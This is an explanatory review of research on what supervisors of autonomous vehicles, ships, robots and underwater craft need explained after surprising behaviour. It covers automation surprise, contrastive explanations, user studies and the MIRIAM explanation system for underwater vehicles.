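# What supervisors of autonomous vehicles, ships and robots need explained after unexpected events

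## Supervising an autonomous system and asking it why

An autonomous system is a machine whose software chooses at least some of its actions. Companies and researchers run or test autonomous cars on public roads, cargo ships, underwater survey vehicles and inspection robots. These machines usually have a supervisor, a person on board or at a distance who oversees them and can approve, correct or take over what they do.

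Supervisors mostly have questions when an autonomous system does something unexpected, such as when a car stops on an empty road or a ship turns to port when everyone on the bridge expected starboard. They may ask why it did that, whether the software registered what was in front of it, and whether it would have done something else a moment earlier. Psychologists, computer scientists and accident investigators have all worked on what a good answer would contain, though many of their studies asked passengers and members of the public rather than trained supervisors. Safety specialists also disagree about how organisations keep people safe, so they want different things explained.

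### What the supervisor does

A supervisor may watch the system for signs of trouble, approve a plan before the system carries it out, answer a request for help, or take over the controls. Few supervisors do all four. The safety driver in a test car mostly watches, and takes over using the steering wheel and pedals. When supervision is remote, driving and assisting are separate jobs. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, added a term for each in 2021, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. A remote driver steers the vehicle, while a remote assistant responds to the vehicle's requests for help or suggests a path and leaves the steering to the vehicle.

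These roles describe what a design expects people to do, which may not be what they do. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver, even if they are in no condition to perform it.

In *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) announced a safety code for autonomous cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary, but the IMO expects a binding version to enter into force in 2032. Under the code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, even when working from a control centre ashore. According to the legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the code also lists abilities the people in charge should have,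 which are to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify the decisions it initiates, and step in or override it. He worries about a "capability gap", where a company gives someone responsibility without the information, time or means to fulfil it.

### Why the unforeseen lands on this person

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the standard account, writing mainly about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The rest, much of which involves abnormal conditions, stays with the operator. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators are trained to follow instructions but are also expected to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

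Automation also makes the person worse at this. Skills fade without use, and even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. It also takes time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once has no time for this and must act on minimum information. A car in traffic leaves far less time than a chemical plant, so the problem is, if anything, worse on the road.

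In *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a literature review for Sweden's nuclear safety regulator, Paries and Somvang (2017) cite NASA figures from flight crews' voluntary reports. The crews handled over 86 percent of "textbook" emergencies well, meaning those with a checklist, but only about 7 percent of those without one. Paries and Somvang conclude that lack of anticipation disrupts people much more than the severity of the threat does. This relies heavily on voluntary reports, and emergencies without a checklist may simply be harder, but reporting habits alone probably don't explain such a wide gap.

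### Three events that look alike

Pilots have a phrase for being puzzled by an aircraft's automation: "What is it doing now?" Researchers call this automation surprise. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) define it as the result of a gap between what the crew expects and what the system does, which the crew discovers only after noticing strange behaviour. Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between new information and expectation, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, so a slow drift off course can surprise a supervisor without startling them.

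Such surprises are common and mostly harmless, at least in airliners. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than one in ten put the aircraft into an undesired state. In 89 percent of cases the responding pilot had noticed the problem without help, while alerting systems caught only 7 percent, though pilots could report only the surprises that somebody noticed. If the aircraft's alerts rarely detect these surprises, a system that offers explanations only when its software detects something odd will often fail to offer one when a person wants it.

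A related idea is situation awareness, which has three levels in the psychologist Mica Endsley's definition: perceiving the things around you, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts this definition. A supervisor can succeed at the first two levels and fail at the third. For example, she may see the other vessel on her screen and understand that her own ship must give way, but not foresee that her ship will do so by slowing down.

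An unexpected event here means anything the supervisor did not foresee, whether it happened in the world or the system did it. People often use the term for three different things without distinguishing them.

The event may be new to the system. In the strict sense, a situation is novel if it falls outside the system's operational design domain (the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather), outside the data they trained the software on, or outside its model of the world. The same situation may be familiar to the supervisor. For example, if a harbour fills with floating saunas and the ship's image classifier has never had one in its training data, a master who has lived in the port for years will still recognise them immediately.

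The event may also be new only to the supervisor. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes an imaginary rover patrolling a store of nuclear waste. On its way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, the rover detects an obstacle and goes to Waypoint C instead. The operator did not know about the obstacle, but the rover's programmers had provided for obstacles, and the rover followed its plan.

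The last possibility is that the supervisor has misread ordinary behaviour. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) gives the example of a household robot whose owner tells it to hang the washing on the balcony. The robot does not move, even when he repeats the order, and he wonders whether it is broken. It is working as designed and has not moved because its software has a forecast of rain.

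Each case calls for a different reply. The rover's operator needs a fact about the world, while the robot's owner needs to know which rule or goal produced the behaviour. The ship's master needs to know that the software had no good match for what its cameras picked up. This should also make her wary of any further reasons the software gives, since they are based on a misreading of the scene.

The Dutch survey hints at how easily pilots can confuse a malfunction with ordinary system behaviour. Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63 percent of their surprises. De Boer and Dekker infer that pilots often did not understand the system, because aviation equipment is too reliable to fail that often. They may well be right, but the questionnaire was anonymous, so no one could check the pilots' accounts against the aircraft's records. Without an explanation, the pilots had much the same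 difficulty telling whether the system had malfunctioned.

### Showing and explaining

Transparency and explanation both help a supervisor understand a machine, but many authors use the words loosely. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman complain that researchers in explainable AI do not agree on what the main terms mean or how they relate. The most useful distinction for supervision comes from the National Academies volume. Transparency is a live display of what the system perceives, what it is doing and what it will do next, such as a map on which the planned route bends around a red patch. An explanation gives the reasons for a past action or recommendation, such as "I went round because radiation there was above my limit."

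What counts as an explanation also depends on who is asking. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a particular kind of person understand something, in a given context and for a given purpose. A log file that explains a great deal to the engineer who wrote the software can therefore explain nothing to a ship's master.

Some programs are easier to explain than others. A belief-desire-intention agent chooses its actions using explicit beliefs (stored statements about itself and its surroundings), desires (its long-term goals), intentions (the goals it is pursuing now) and a library of plans. Luckcuck and colleagues propose such an agent for their rover. For example, the software turns sensor data into the belief "there is an obstacle between A and B", which triggers a change of plan. A separate component stores each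 step and can list the steps in order when a supervisor asks for a reason.

Luckcuck and colleagues leave tasks such as recognising objects in images to machine learning, which limits what the stored steps can explain. An operator can learn from them that the rover turned because it had detected an obstacle, but not why the image software labelled a patch of pixels an obstacle. The suggested remedy is only to show her the picture and let her check. The architecture was a proposal with a worked example, and no operators had tried it.

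The operator's question in that example, "why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?", is contrastive. Philosophers call what happened the fact (here, going to C) and the alternative the foil (going to B). A contrastive explanation gives only what made the difference between the two. The rover's battery level and its duty to take radiation readings apply equally to both waypoints, so the answer can leave them out and mention only the obstacle. The question has the same form for a ship that could follow any of a thousand slightly different courses, although finding what made the difference then takes some mathematics.

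People often leave the foil unstated, and answers go wrong when they address a different one. "Why did you stop?" might mean "instead of driving on" or "instead of pulling over first". Saying that a pedestrian was in the road answers the first question but not the second.

### What supervisors ask, and what "how sure" means

After an unexpected event, a supervisor's questions come down to roughly these:

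1. What happened?
2. Why this route, or this action?
3. Was the situation new to you?
4. What else did you consider, and how sure were you?
5. What will you do next?

A good live display may answer the first and last questions before anyone asks them. Contrastive answers usually address the second. The third is difficult because the system can answer it only if its makers gave it a way to detect that a situation falls outside its experience. At Level 3 of the driving standard, where a person stands ready to take over, the driving system is supposed to determine when it is about to leave its operational design domain and ask that person to intervene in good time, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. The person gets no request if the system fails to detect that it is nearing this limit.

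In a variant of the last question, an inspector might ask about something the rover will refuse to do, such as "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" Luckcuck and colleagues would have the agent run through the instruction without moving and report what blocked it, for instance that X is too close to a storage drum. This lets the inspector test a safety rule before anything goes wrong.

An operator who asks a rover "How sure were you?" could be asking about several kinds of uncertainty. The rover may be uncertain about causes, as when a high radiation reading could come from a leaking drum or a faulty sensor. It may be uncertain about what an object is, as when a dark shape ahead could be a fallen drum or a shadow. It may also be uncertain about the best action. Even if it is quite certain that the shape is a drum, its software might rate waiting and going around as almost equally good. If the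 rover reports only that it is "70 percent confident", the operator can't tell which kind of uncertainty she is dealing with. She needs to know, because she would test the sensor in the first case, look at the camera image in the second, and make the choice herself in the third.

The National Academies committee uses a slightly different list of uncertainties, running from doubtful data through classification and prediction to whether a chosen action will work. The list is meant for someone deciding what to do now. It has no separate entry for uncertainty about causes, which matters more to someone working out what has already happened.

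People often benefit from being told how uncertain the system is, but the information can add to their workload. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, which the National Academies committee describes, participants could follow a software agent's advice or reject it. When the display showed the agent's uncertainty as well as its reasoning, correct use of the advice rose by only 2 percent, while correct rejection of bad advice rose by 14 percent. The second gain matters more for a supervisor, whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Other studies in the same review found that confidence information changed how long people took to decide, and one found that it increased their workload.

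### Seconds during the event, hours afterwards

An explanation that helps an engineer the next morning may be useless or even harmful while the car is still moving. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger divide explanations into those given before, during and after an event in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*. Before handing back control, a car can describe the unfamiliar situation ahead to its driver in some detail. During emergency braking, there is time for a few words at most. After an accident, an engineer or a court can take as long as needed to find out whether something malfunctioned.

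A supervisor who asks why during an unexpected event has little time and little capacity to take in the answer. In *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, a survey of 92 commercial, military and private pilots, automation surprises were among the events with the highest mental workload. Luckcuck and colleagues accordingly want shorter answers in an emergency. Explaining everything in advance would not solve the problem. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of research on self-driving cars, warns that a car that explains every routine action will overload its users, and recommends explaining behaviour that departs from what they expect.

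The National Academies committee thinks that in fast, time-limited work, people will decide mainly from the live display, and explanations will mostly improve their understanding for next time. Some researchers it cites argue that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system as it runs, and would move the whole effort into training, briefings and reviews afterwards. The committee leaves the question open and asks for more research. That seems fair, since the answer probably differs between a drone operator with four seconds and a ship's master with ten minutes. When there is time, an explanation can also inform the decision itself. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) presents a method for designing drone missions in which designers work out in advance when a drone will need to explain itself and when a person might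 overrule it based on the explanation.

Afterwards, the supervisor can ask follow-up questions, try a different foil, and check the answers against other evidence. Investigators can also work without the system's own account. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a way to look for the causes of a failure by analysing outcomes, without access to the software's internals, which is useful when an outside supplier built the part that failed. Most of this depends on what the system recorded at the time. According to da Luz, the shipping code asks ships to keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of remote operations and automated decisions. If the record includes the course the ship took but not the courses its software rejected, an investigator will struggle to explain why the ship did not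 do something else.

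## Experiments on what people ask when a robot or car surprises them

Trained supervisors are scarce and busy, so most experiments on explanation recruit other people, such as university staff and students, licensed drivers, and people who answer online surveys for pay. These participants watch videos, read descriptions of events or ride in a simulator instead of supervising a working machine.

### Surprise and the wish for an explanation

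Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 students, researchers and faculty members about a household robot's odd behavior in a kitchen. In one example, a robot asked to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher goes to the dishwasher first and opens it, even though the table is closer. Participants rated how much each action surprised them, from 1 to 5, and said whether they would like an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

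This figure describes odds, not probabilities, so the paper is mistaken in taking it to mean that people were over three times as likely to want an explanation. If the ratings went into the model unchanged, someone who felt no surprise would want an explanation about 42 percent of the time, and someone in the middle of the scale about 89 percent. The link between surprise and wanting an explanation is probably real, but these figures are rough, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and the analysis seems to treat them as independent. The researchers also chose every action because people were likely to find it odd, so the survey provides little evidence about routine behaviour.

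A larger experiment did include routine behaviour. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 participants watched 16 videos covering seven types of situation and rated ways the robot could respond afterwards, such as apologising, asking for help or explaining why it acted as it did. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot simply did its job. Some of the other situations were quite mild, such as a robot being unsure of its path or taking a poor route, both of which are in the list of videos in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*.

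Why-questions are less common when little has gone wrong. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched videos or read scenarios of robots doing household chores. Only 9.8 percent were why-questions, while 21.4 percent were about details of the task, such as which ingredients the robot had put in a salad, and 12.6 percent were about what else the robot could do. The dataset mostly shows what people ask a robot that is behaving well, because the videos came from public demonstrations and only a few of the written scenarios included a failure, such as a broken plate.

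Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to answer each of their questions. They gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would deal with a problem or make sure it was working correctly, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" Why-questions received the second-lowest ratings. People may care more about what-if questions before anything goes wrong and more about why-questions afterwards, though the study did not test this.

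Wang and colleagues used their result to design a rule for when a robot should explain itself. For each of its actions, the robot keeps a list of the actions its user would expect next. For example, people expect a robot that opens a door to go through it. If the robot's next action is not on the list, it explains the action and adds it to the list. This may work better than aircraft alerts, which missed most of the Dutch pilots' surprises, because the robot responds to a mismatch with the person's expectations rather than a fault in the machine. The rule is crude, though, because once the robot has explained why it opened the dishwasher first, it will not explain this the next time, even if its reason is completely different.

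### What people ask

People ask different questions depending on how much they can already tell from watching. Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, analysed answers from 372 people who had watched a video of a robot failing to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but nobody told the participants this. In the six versions of the video, the robot did nothing, turned its head towards the cup, or turned its head and repeatedly moved its arm towards the cup, each with or without a shake of the head.

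Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions. When the robot did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour. When it shook its head without moving its arm, they asked why it had disobeyed. When it kept reaching, they asked why. The researchers had meant the gestures to hint that the cup was too far away, but the gestures mostly gave people something else to ask about.

The most common reason participants gave for wanting an explanation was that the robot had not done what they expected (98 people). Another 82 wanted to confirm that it would do the task, would do it correctly, or was capable of it. Another 43 wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed, and 21 wanted to correct their own mistake, in case their request was the problem. These last two groups are small, but their reasons are the closest to a supervisor's, because they wanted to act on the explanation.

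*The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (Han, Phillips and Yanco, 2021), the fuller report of this work, covers 366 participants and a repeat of the experiment with another 366 after 15 months. The main conclusions held in the repeat. People wanted the robot to explain itself on the spot, with a concise summary and answers to only a few follow-up questions. Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld later ran a related in-person experiment in which 24 people saw a robot fail at picking up and placing blocks. These participants also preferred speech to gestures and visual cues.

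People also ask for different things after a failure than after a surprise. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), participants wanted to fix or reprogram a robot that had failed, but when a robot did something unexpected without failing, they wanted enough detail to see the situation from its perspective. Supervisors often can't tell whether unexpected behavior is a failure, so they may need to ask that first.

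In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) first collected questions from 17 licensed American drivers. Each driver watched six 30-second videos filmed through a windscreen. Two were uneventful, two showed near-crashes and two showed crashes. The drivers could then type questions to the car, and a researcher posing as its software typed the answers. They had few or no questions about the uneventful drives. Across all six videos they asked over 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups.

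| What the question was for | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| Learning what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "Can you normally see what the road signs say?" |
| Testing a guess about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
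| Learning the car's situation and condition | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

Many of the questions people asked were not why-questions. After a crash, people wanted to know about injuries and damage, and whether the car could safely continue. Some offered to help. Explicit "why not" and what-if questions were much less common, although people who contested a decision often had an alternative in mind. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane, and learned that it was avoiding a vehicle behind. The participant then asked whether it could have used the right lane, and learned that another car was approaching there.

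On average, people asked three or four follow-up questions for each main question, which seems at odds with the "few follow-ups" that people wanted from the robot with the cup. This is probably because there was little to say beyond the cup being out of reach, while the lane change involved vehicles that the forward-facing camera did not show.

People also ask different questions depending on what they think caused the event. In *Investigating Car Drivers' Information Demand after Safety and Security Critical Incidents*, Gröber, Fassl and colleagues (2021) surveyed 60 American car owners about two imaginary events. In one, a car on autopilot hit a row of construction barrels while its driver was answering a text message. In the other, a car did not unlock until the driver pressed the key a second time. Some participants learned from the car's display that a hacker had caused both events,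 others learned that a technical fault had, and the rest got no explanation.

Whatever the cause, people wanted to know what had happened and why, and many wanted a warning. If they believed the cause was a technical fault, they also asked about the state of the faulty part. If they believed it was an attack, they asked who had done it, when and how, and what would prevent another. Some who thought they had used the key wrongly asked how many clicks it needed.

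Nobody suspected an attack unless the display mentioned one. This is a problem for any system that explains only when asked, because people are unlikely to ask about a cause they have not thought of. Even among the 17 people who read that a hacker had steered the car into the barrels, seven said they would drive on manually, and only two said they would call the police or have the car towed. Gröber and colleagues therefore recommend telling drivers what to do next as well as what went wrong.

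### Which answers help

Wang and colleagues also asked their 33 participants to rate the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. The highest-rated kind, at 4.38, gave only the decisive facts, such as that the robot cannot open the dishwasher while holding cups. Adding an unnecessary action lowered the score to 4.06. A long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and a long list of its intentions scored 3.34. Explanations that gave only the action or only the overall goal were rated least useful, at 1.53 and 1.59.

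The low score for goals is surprising given the results of *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 54 people explained a car's behaviour in short animated traffic scenes, and 382 others rated the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was how far an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions. One likely reason for the difference is that the robot's user had given it the task and already knew its goal, whereas the people rating the explanations had not been told where the car was going. A supervisor who has just approved a ship's destination likewise gains little from hearing it again.

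Gyevnar and colleagues also found that people preferred explanations of purpose to counterfactual ones, which describe how the scene would have to change for the car to act differently. This doesn't count against contrastive explanation, because the request for a purpose was itself contrastive. It asked why the car "took these actions over different actions", which includes both a fact (the actions taken) and a foil (the alternatives). The instructions to participants, however, used the word "contrastive" for the counterfactual kind.

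Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested contrastive answers directly. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, and the method works by removing reasons from a full explanation. Take an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen using a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or it can pay for good coffee at a shop. It picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

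- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the contrastive explanation needs only the second and fifth parts, because the others apply equally to both cards. Across 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, so the difference in length grew with the size of the problem.

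Winikoff then showed people three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Participants received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Winikoff analysed 104 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted the machines more than those who received full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the two groups rated the quality of their explanations about equally. When all participants compared the two kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

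A badly chosen foil may explain one of the cases in which people preferred the full explanation. The contrastive answer compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to flipping it by tossing. The pancake was ready to flip either way, so the answer left out that reason. Anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment got no answer. Winikoff suggests letting users state the foil themselves, which seems sensible, at least when they have time.

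A person must also know what to ask. In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues showed 83 other drivers six videos of crashes and near-crashes. One group only watched the videos. A second also read an account of each event written in the car's voice. A third could question a language model playing the car, and a fourth could do both. All four groups then took a quiz about what had happened.

The median score was 56.7 for people who only watched and 58.3 for those who could also ask questions but had no written account, which was not a statistically significant difference. The median was 65.1 for people who read the account, whether or not they could also ask questions. So the written account improved people's understanding of the event, but being able to ask questions had no measurable effect. The language model that answered the questions was an early one (a version of GPT-3), but about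 95 percent of its answers about the events were correct. The main problem was that only 42 percent of the questions from the questions-only group were about the event they had just watched.

The results call for caution because the researchers drew the quiz from the same expert notes as the written accounts, so part of the gain may be people remembering what they had just read. The videos also came from ordinary cars with human drivers, which sometimes made the answers strange. When one participant asked why the car had got so close to the vehicle in front, the model's answer was that its attention had been on communication. This presumably described the human driver's lapse, and would be an odd explanation from a self-driving car. Still, it seems wise to give a short account first and take questions afterwards, especially for people who don't know what they have missed.

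### When an explanation makes things worse

In two of Winikoff's six scenarios, one with the pancake robot and one with the drone, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who received none. The machines had acted well, so these doubts were misplaced. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. A list of reasons may also give people something to disagree with.

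Detail can also unsettle people by revealing mistakes. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality driving simulator. A voice announced what was ahead and why the car was stopping or changing lanes. On one ride the voice was vague, calling every pedestrian a "road user" and every car or bicycle a "vehicle". On the other two it was specific, which exposed any errors in what the car had recognised. One of these rides had one wrong announcement out of 22, which called a car a van. The other had 12 wrong out of 24, including a pedestrian announced as a cyclist. None of these errors affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides.

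Average anxiety, on a seven-point scale, was 2.8 on both the vague ride and the specific ride with one error, and 3.9 on the ride with many errors. Feelings of safety averaged 4.89 on the vague ride, 4.93 on the specific ride with one error, and 3.9 on the ride with many errors. The difference between the first two was not significant, so the results don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe. The urge to take over was stronger on the ride with many errors than on the vague ride, but not significantly stronger than on the specific ride with one error.

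Detailed explanations bothered passengers only when they showed that the car was often wrong. On the ride with many errors, one participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt unable to, because they wanted to be sure the car was making the right decisions. Having to monitor the car makes the ride worse for a passenger, but safety drivers are supposed to do it.

### From passengers to supervisors

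The link between surprise and questions is the finding most likely to hold for trained supervisors. It appeared with kitchen robots and cars, in surveys and in the laboratory, and airline pilots ask "What is it doing now?" despite years of training. But training should change which events surprise people. A safety driver who has often felt the car brake for drifting plastic bags will probably stop asking about it.

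The wording and subject of the questions are less likely to carry over to supervisors. Even among the lay users that Wachowiak and colleagues recruited, novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while people with more experience of robots asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions. Only four of the 100 had ever programmed a robot, so very few of the "experienced" people were experts. The drivers in the first study by Molaei and colleagues treated the car as a single thing with eyes, and asked questions like "Is the lighting good for you to see?" Someone who knows that the car has radar, which works in the dark, would be more likely to ask which sensor missed the pedestrian. Other researchers have put such questions directly to experienced mariners and nuclear workers, whose answers are a better guide than guesses based on passengers.

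The participants also had no duty to act. Molaei and colleagues told their participants that they could not take over, Omeiza and colleagues did not let anyone take control during the rides, and in the survey by Gröber and colleagues the car was no longer moving when the questions came. Some people in the second driving study asked as many as eleven questions about one video, which a remote assistant can't do with a stopped car and a queue of traffic behind it.

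Many of these experiments measured trust, satisfaction or preference, which matter to a company that wants people to ride in its cars, but a supervisor needs to approve good decisions and stop bad ones. Winikoff's machines acted well, so more trust in them was an improvement. If a machine is sometimes wrong, an explanation that increases trust in all its decisions could make a supervisor worse at her job. Mercado and colleagues came closer to measuring what supervisors do by counting how often people rejected bad advice.

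Supervisors may also want more detail than passengers do. Omeiza and colleagues expect that telling operators about flaws in a car's perception would help them recognise when to take control. This is plausible, but all the errors revealed in their experiment were harmless, so an operator who took over after each one would have interrupted a car that was driving correctly. To test whether more detail helps, researchers would need to show trained operators both harmless and dangerous errors and count how often they took over for each.

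## Underwater vehicles: several possible causes for one odd manoeuvre

An autonomous underwater vehicle is a crewless craft, often shaped like a torpedo, that surveys the seabed or inspects pipelines for hours at a time. Its operator sits on a boat or ashore and cannot see it. She watches a marker on a chart, which updates only when a message gets through. Underwater messages have to travel as sound, which is slow and unreliable. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in a Scottish sea loch using modems that could send at most 13.9 kilobits per second, with a range of 3.5 kilometres.

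An underwater vehicle makes many decisions while it is out of contact with its operator. Neptune, a program made by the Edinburgh company SeeByte, lets an operator set objectives, such as areas to survey, and shows a provisional route. Once the mission starts, the program may change the route or swap objectives between vehicles because of currents or new sensor readings. A vehicle that leaves the provisional route may therefore be working normally.

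An underwater vehicle may also stop its task and surface. GPS signals do not reach it underwater, so it surfaces from time to time to correct its estimated position, which engineers call getting a GPS fix. An experienced operator could think of several reasons for such a change in behaviour, while a novice might not be able to guess at one, according to *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022). Operators who don't understand what a vehicle is doing may interrupt a mission that was going well.

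Most of the studies in this section recruited people who work with underwater vehicles or other robots. These participants are closer to real supervisors than passengers are, although many were software developers rather than operators.

### How MIRIAM answers "why" and "why not"

Heriot-Watt University and SeeByte built MIRIAM, a chat program that runs beside SeeByte's chart display. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, describe how it answers a question about a vehicle's behaviour:

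1. An expert watches recorded missions on the chart display and says aloud why the vehicle is doing what it does.
2. The researchers arrange these reasons in a decision tree. A behaviour, such as spiralling up, is at the top, with general reasons below it and more detailed ones below those.
3. When an operator asks why, the program checks the tree against the mission's current status and history. It keeps the reasons that fit and gives each a confidence value.
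4. The program puts the reasons into ready-made sentence templates. It reports confidence above 80 percent as high, from 40 to 80 percent as medium, and below 40 percent as low.

The researchers used templates because their customers, such as the military and energy companies, prefer wording that does not vary.

Suppose a vehicle starts spiralling upwards on its way to a survey area, and the operator asks why. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence. The vehicle may be getting a GPS fix, or it may be moving to its safe depth of five metres. When the operator asks again after the vehicle has reached the survey area, the program has more data and gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

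"Why not" questions use the same tree. In another example, the operator sees on the chart that the vehicle has not had a GPS fix for some time, which could mean something is wrong. She asks why it isn't getting one, and MIRIAM replies that the vehicle is not allowed to get one while travelling to its next point, a rule the chart does not show.

### What an expert's tree can get wrong

The tree contains one person's account of why the vehicle behaves as it does. This makes the method flexible, since an expert can talk through the behaviour of any vehicle, including one run by a neural network that nobody can interpret. It also means that an explanation can fit the tree and still be false.

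The expert may have left out a cause. In the spiralling example, the GPS fix and the safe depth each had a confidence of at least 40 percent. If these are real probabilities and only one reason can be right, at most 20 percent is left for everything else. But a damaged fin might also make a vehicle spiral, and if the expert never mentioned that, MIRIAM would still give the same two reasons with the same confidence. The tree can also go out of date, because companies keep adding behaviours to their software.

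Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expect the explanations to match how operators think, because the expert comes from the same group as the operators, which should make the explanations easy to follow. But if operators and experts share a mistaken belief about the vehicle, MIRIAM's explanations will contain it too.

MIRIAM needs correct data as well as a correct tree. If it has the wrong position for a vehicle, it may rule out the true reason for a manoeuvre. The sea loch trial, its first with a real vehicle, exposed two assumptions carried over from the simulator. The simulated vehicles were always within reach by Wi-Fi, while the real one was often reachable only by sound. The real vehicle's messages also had a different format, which affected the GPS location that MIRIAM received, although the mission plan and objectives came through correctly.

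### One cause or several

Researchers describe explanations like MIRIAM's by their soundness, which is how accurately they give the reasons, and their completeness, which is how many of the possible reasons they give. An answer that mentions only the GPS fix may be sound, but it is incomplete if the vehicle could also be moving to its safe depth. The terms come from *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of software that recommends songs. Participants understood the software best when explanations were high in both.

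Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested whether this also holds for underwater vehicles. They split 21 people who worked on software for these vehicles, including operators and engineers, into three groups of seven. Everyone watched the same three mission videos, in which an operator questioned MIRIAM, but each group saw a different style of answer. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had increased their understanding of what the vehicles were doing and of how such vehicles work.

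| Style of answer | Example | What the vehicles were doing | How they work | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, brief | A GPS fix, or a move to its safe depth | 6.14 | 5.57 | 72% |
| Several reasons, detailed | A GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data, or a move to its safe depth of 5 metres | 5.57 | 5.05 | 77% |
| One reason, detailed | A GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data | 5.19 | 4.81 | 68% |

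The brief list scored significantly higher than both other styles on understanding. The differences in trust were not significant.

The brief answers were as accurate as the long ones, although Chiyah Garcia and colleagues called them low in soundness. "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" is true whether or not the answer also gives the purpose of the fix. The experiment in effect varied the amount of detail, and its clearest finding is that these professionals preferred less detail. They probably already knew why a vehicle would need an accurate position before a survey.

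The evidence that several reasons are better than one is weaker. The fairest comparison is between the two detailed styles, which differed only in the number of reasons, and the list's advantage there fell just short of statistical significance. No group received a single brief reason, so the brief list may have succeeded mostly because it was brief. The statistics also look too favourable, because one reported test result is larger than 21 scores with this much overlap could produce. The analysis probably counted several answers from the same person as if they came from different people. Participants also rated their own understanding, and the study did not test it.

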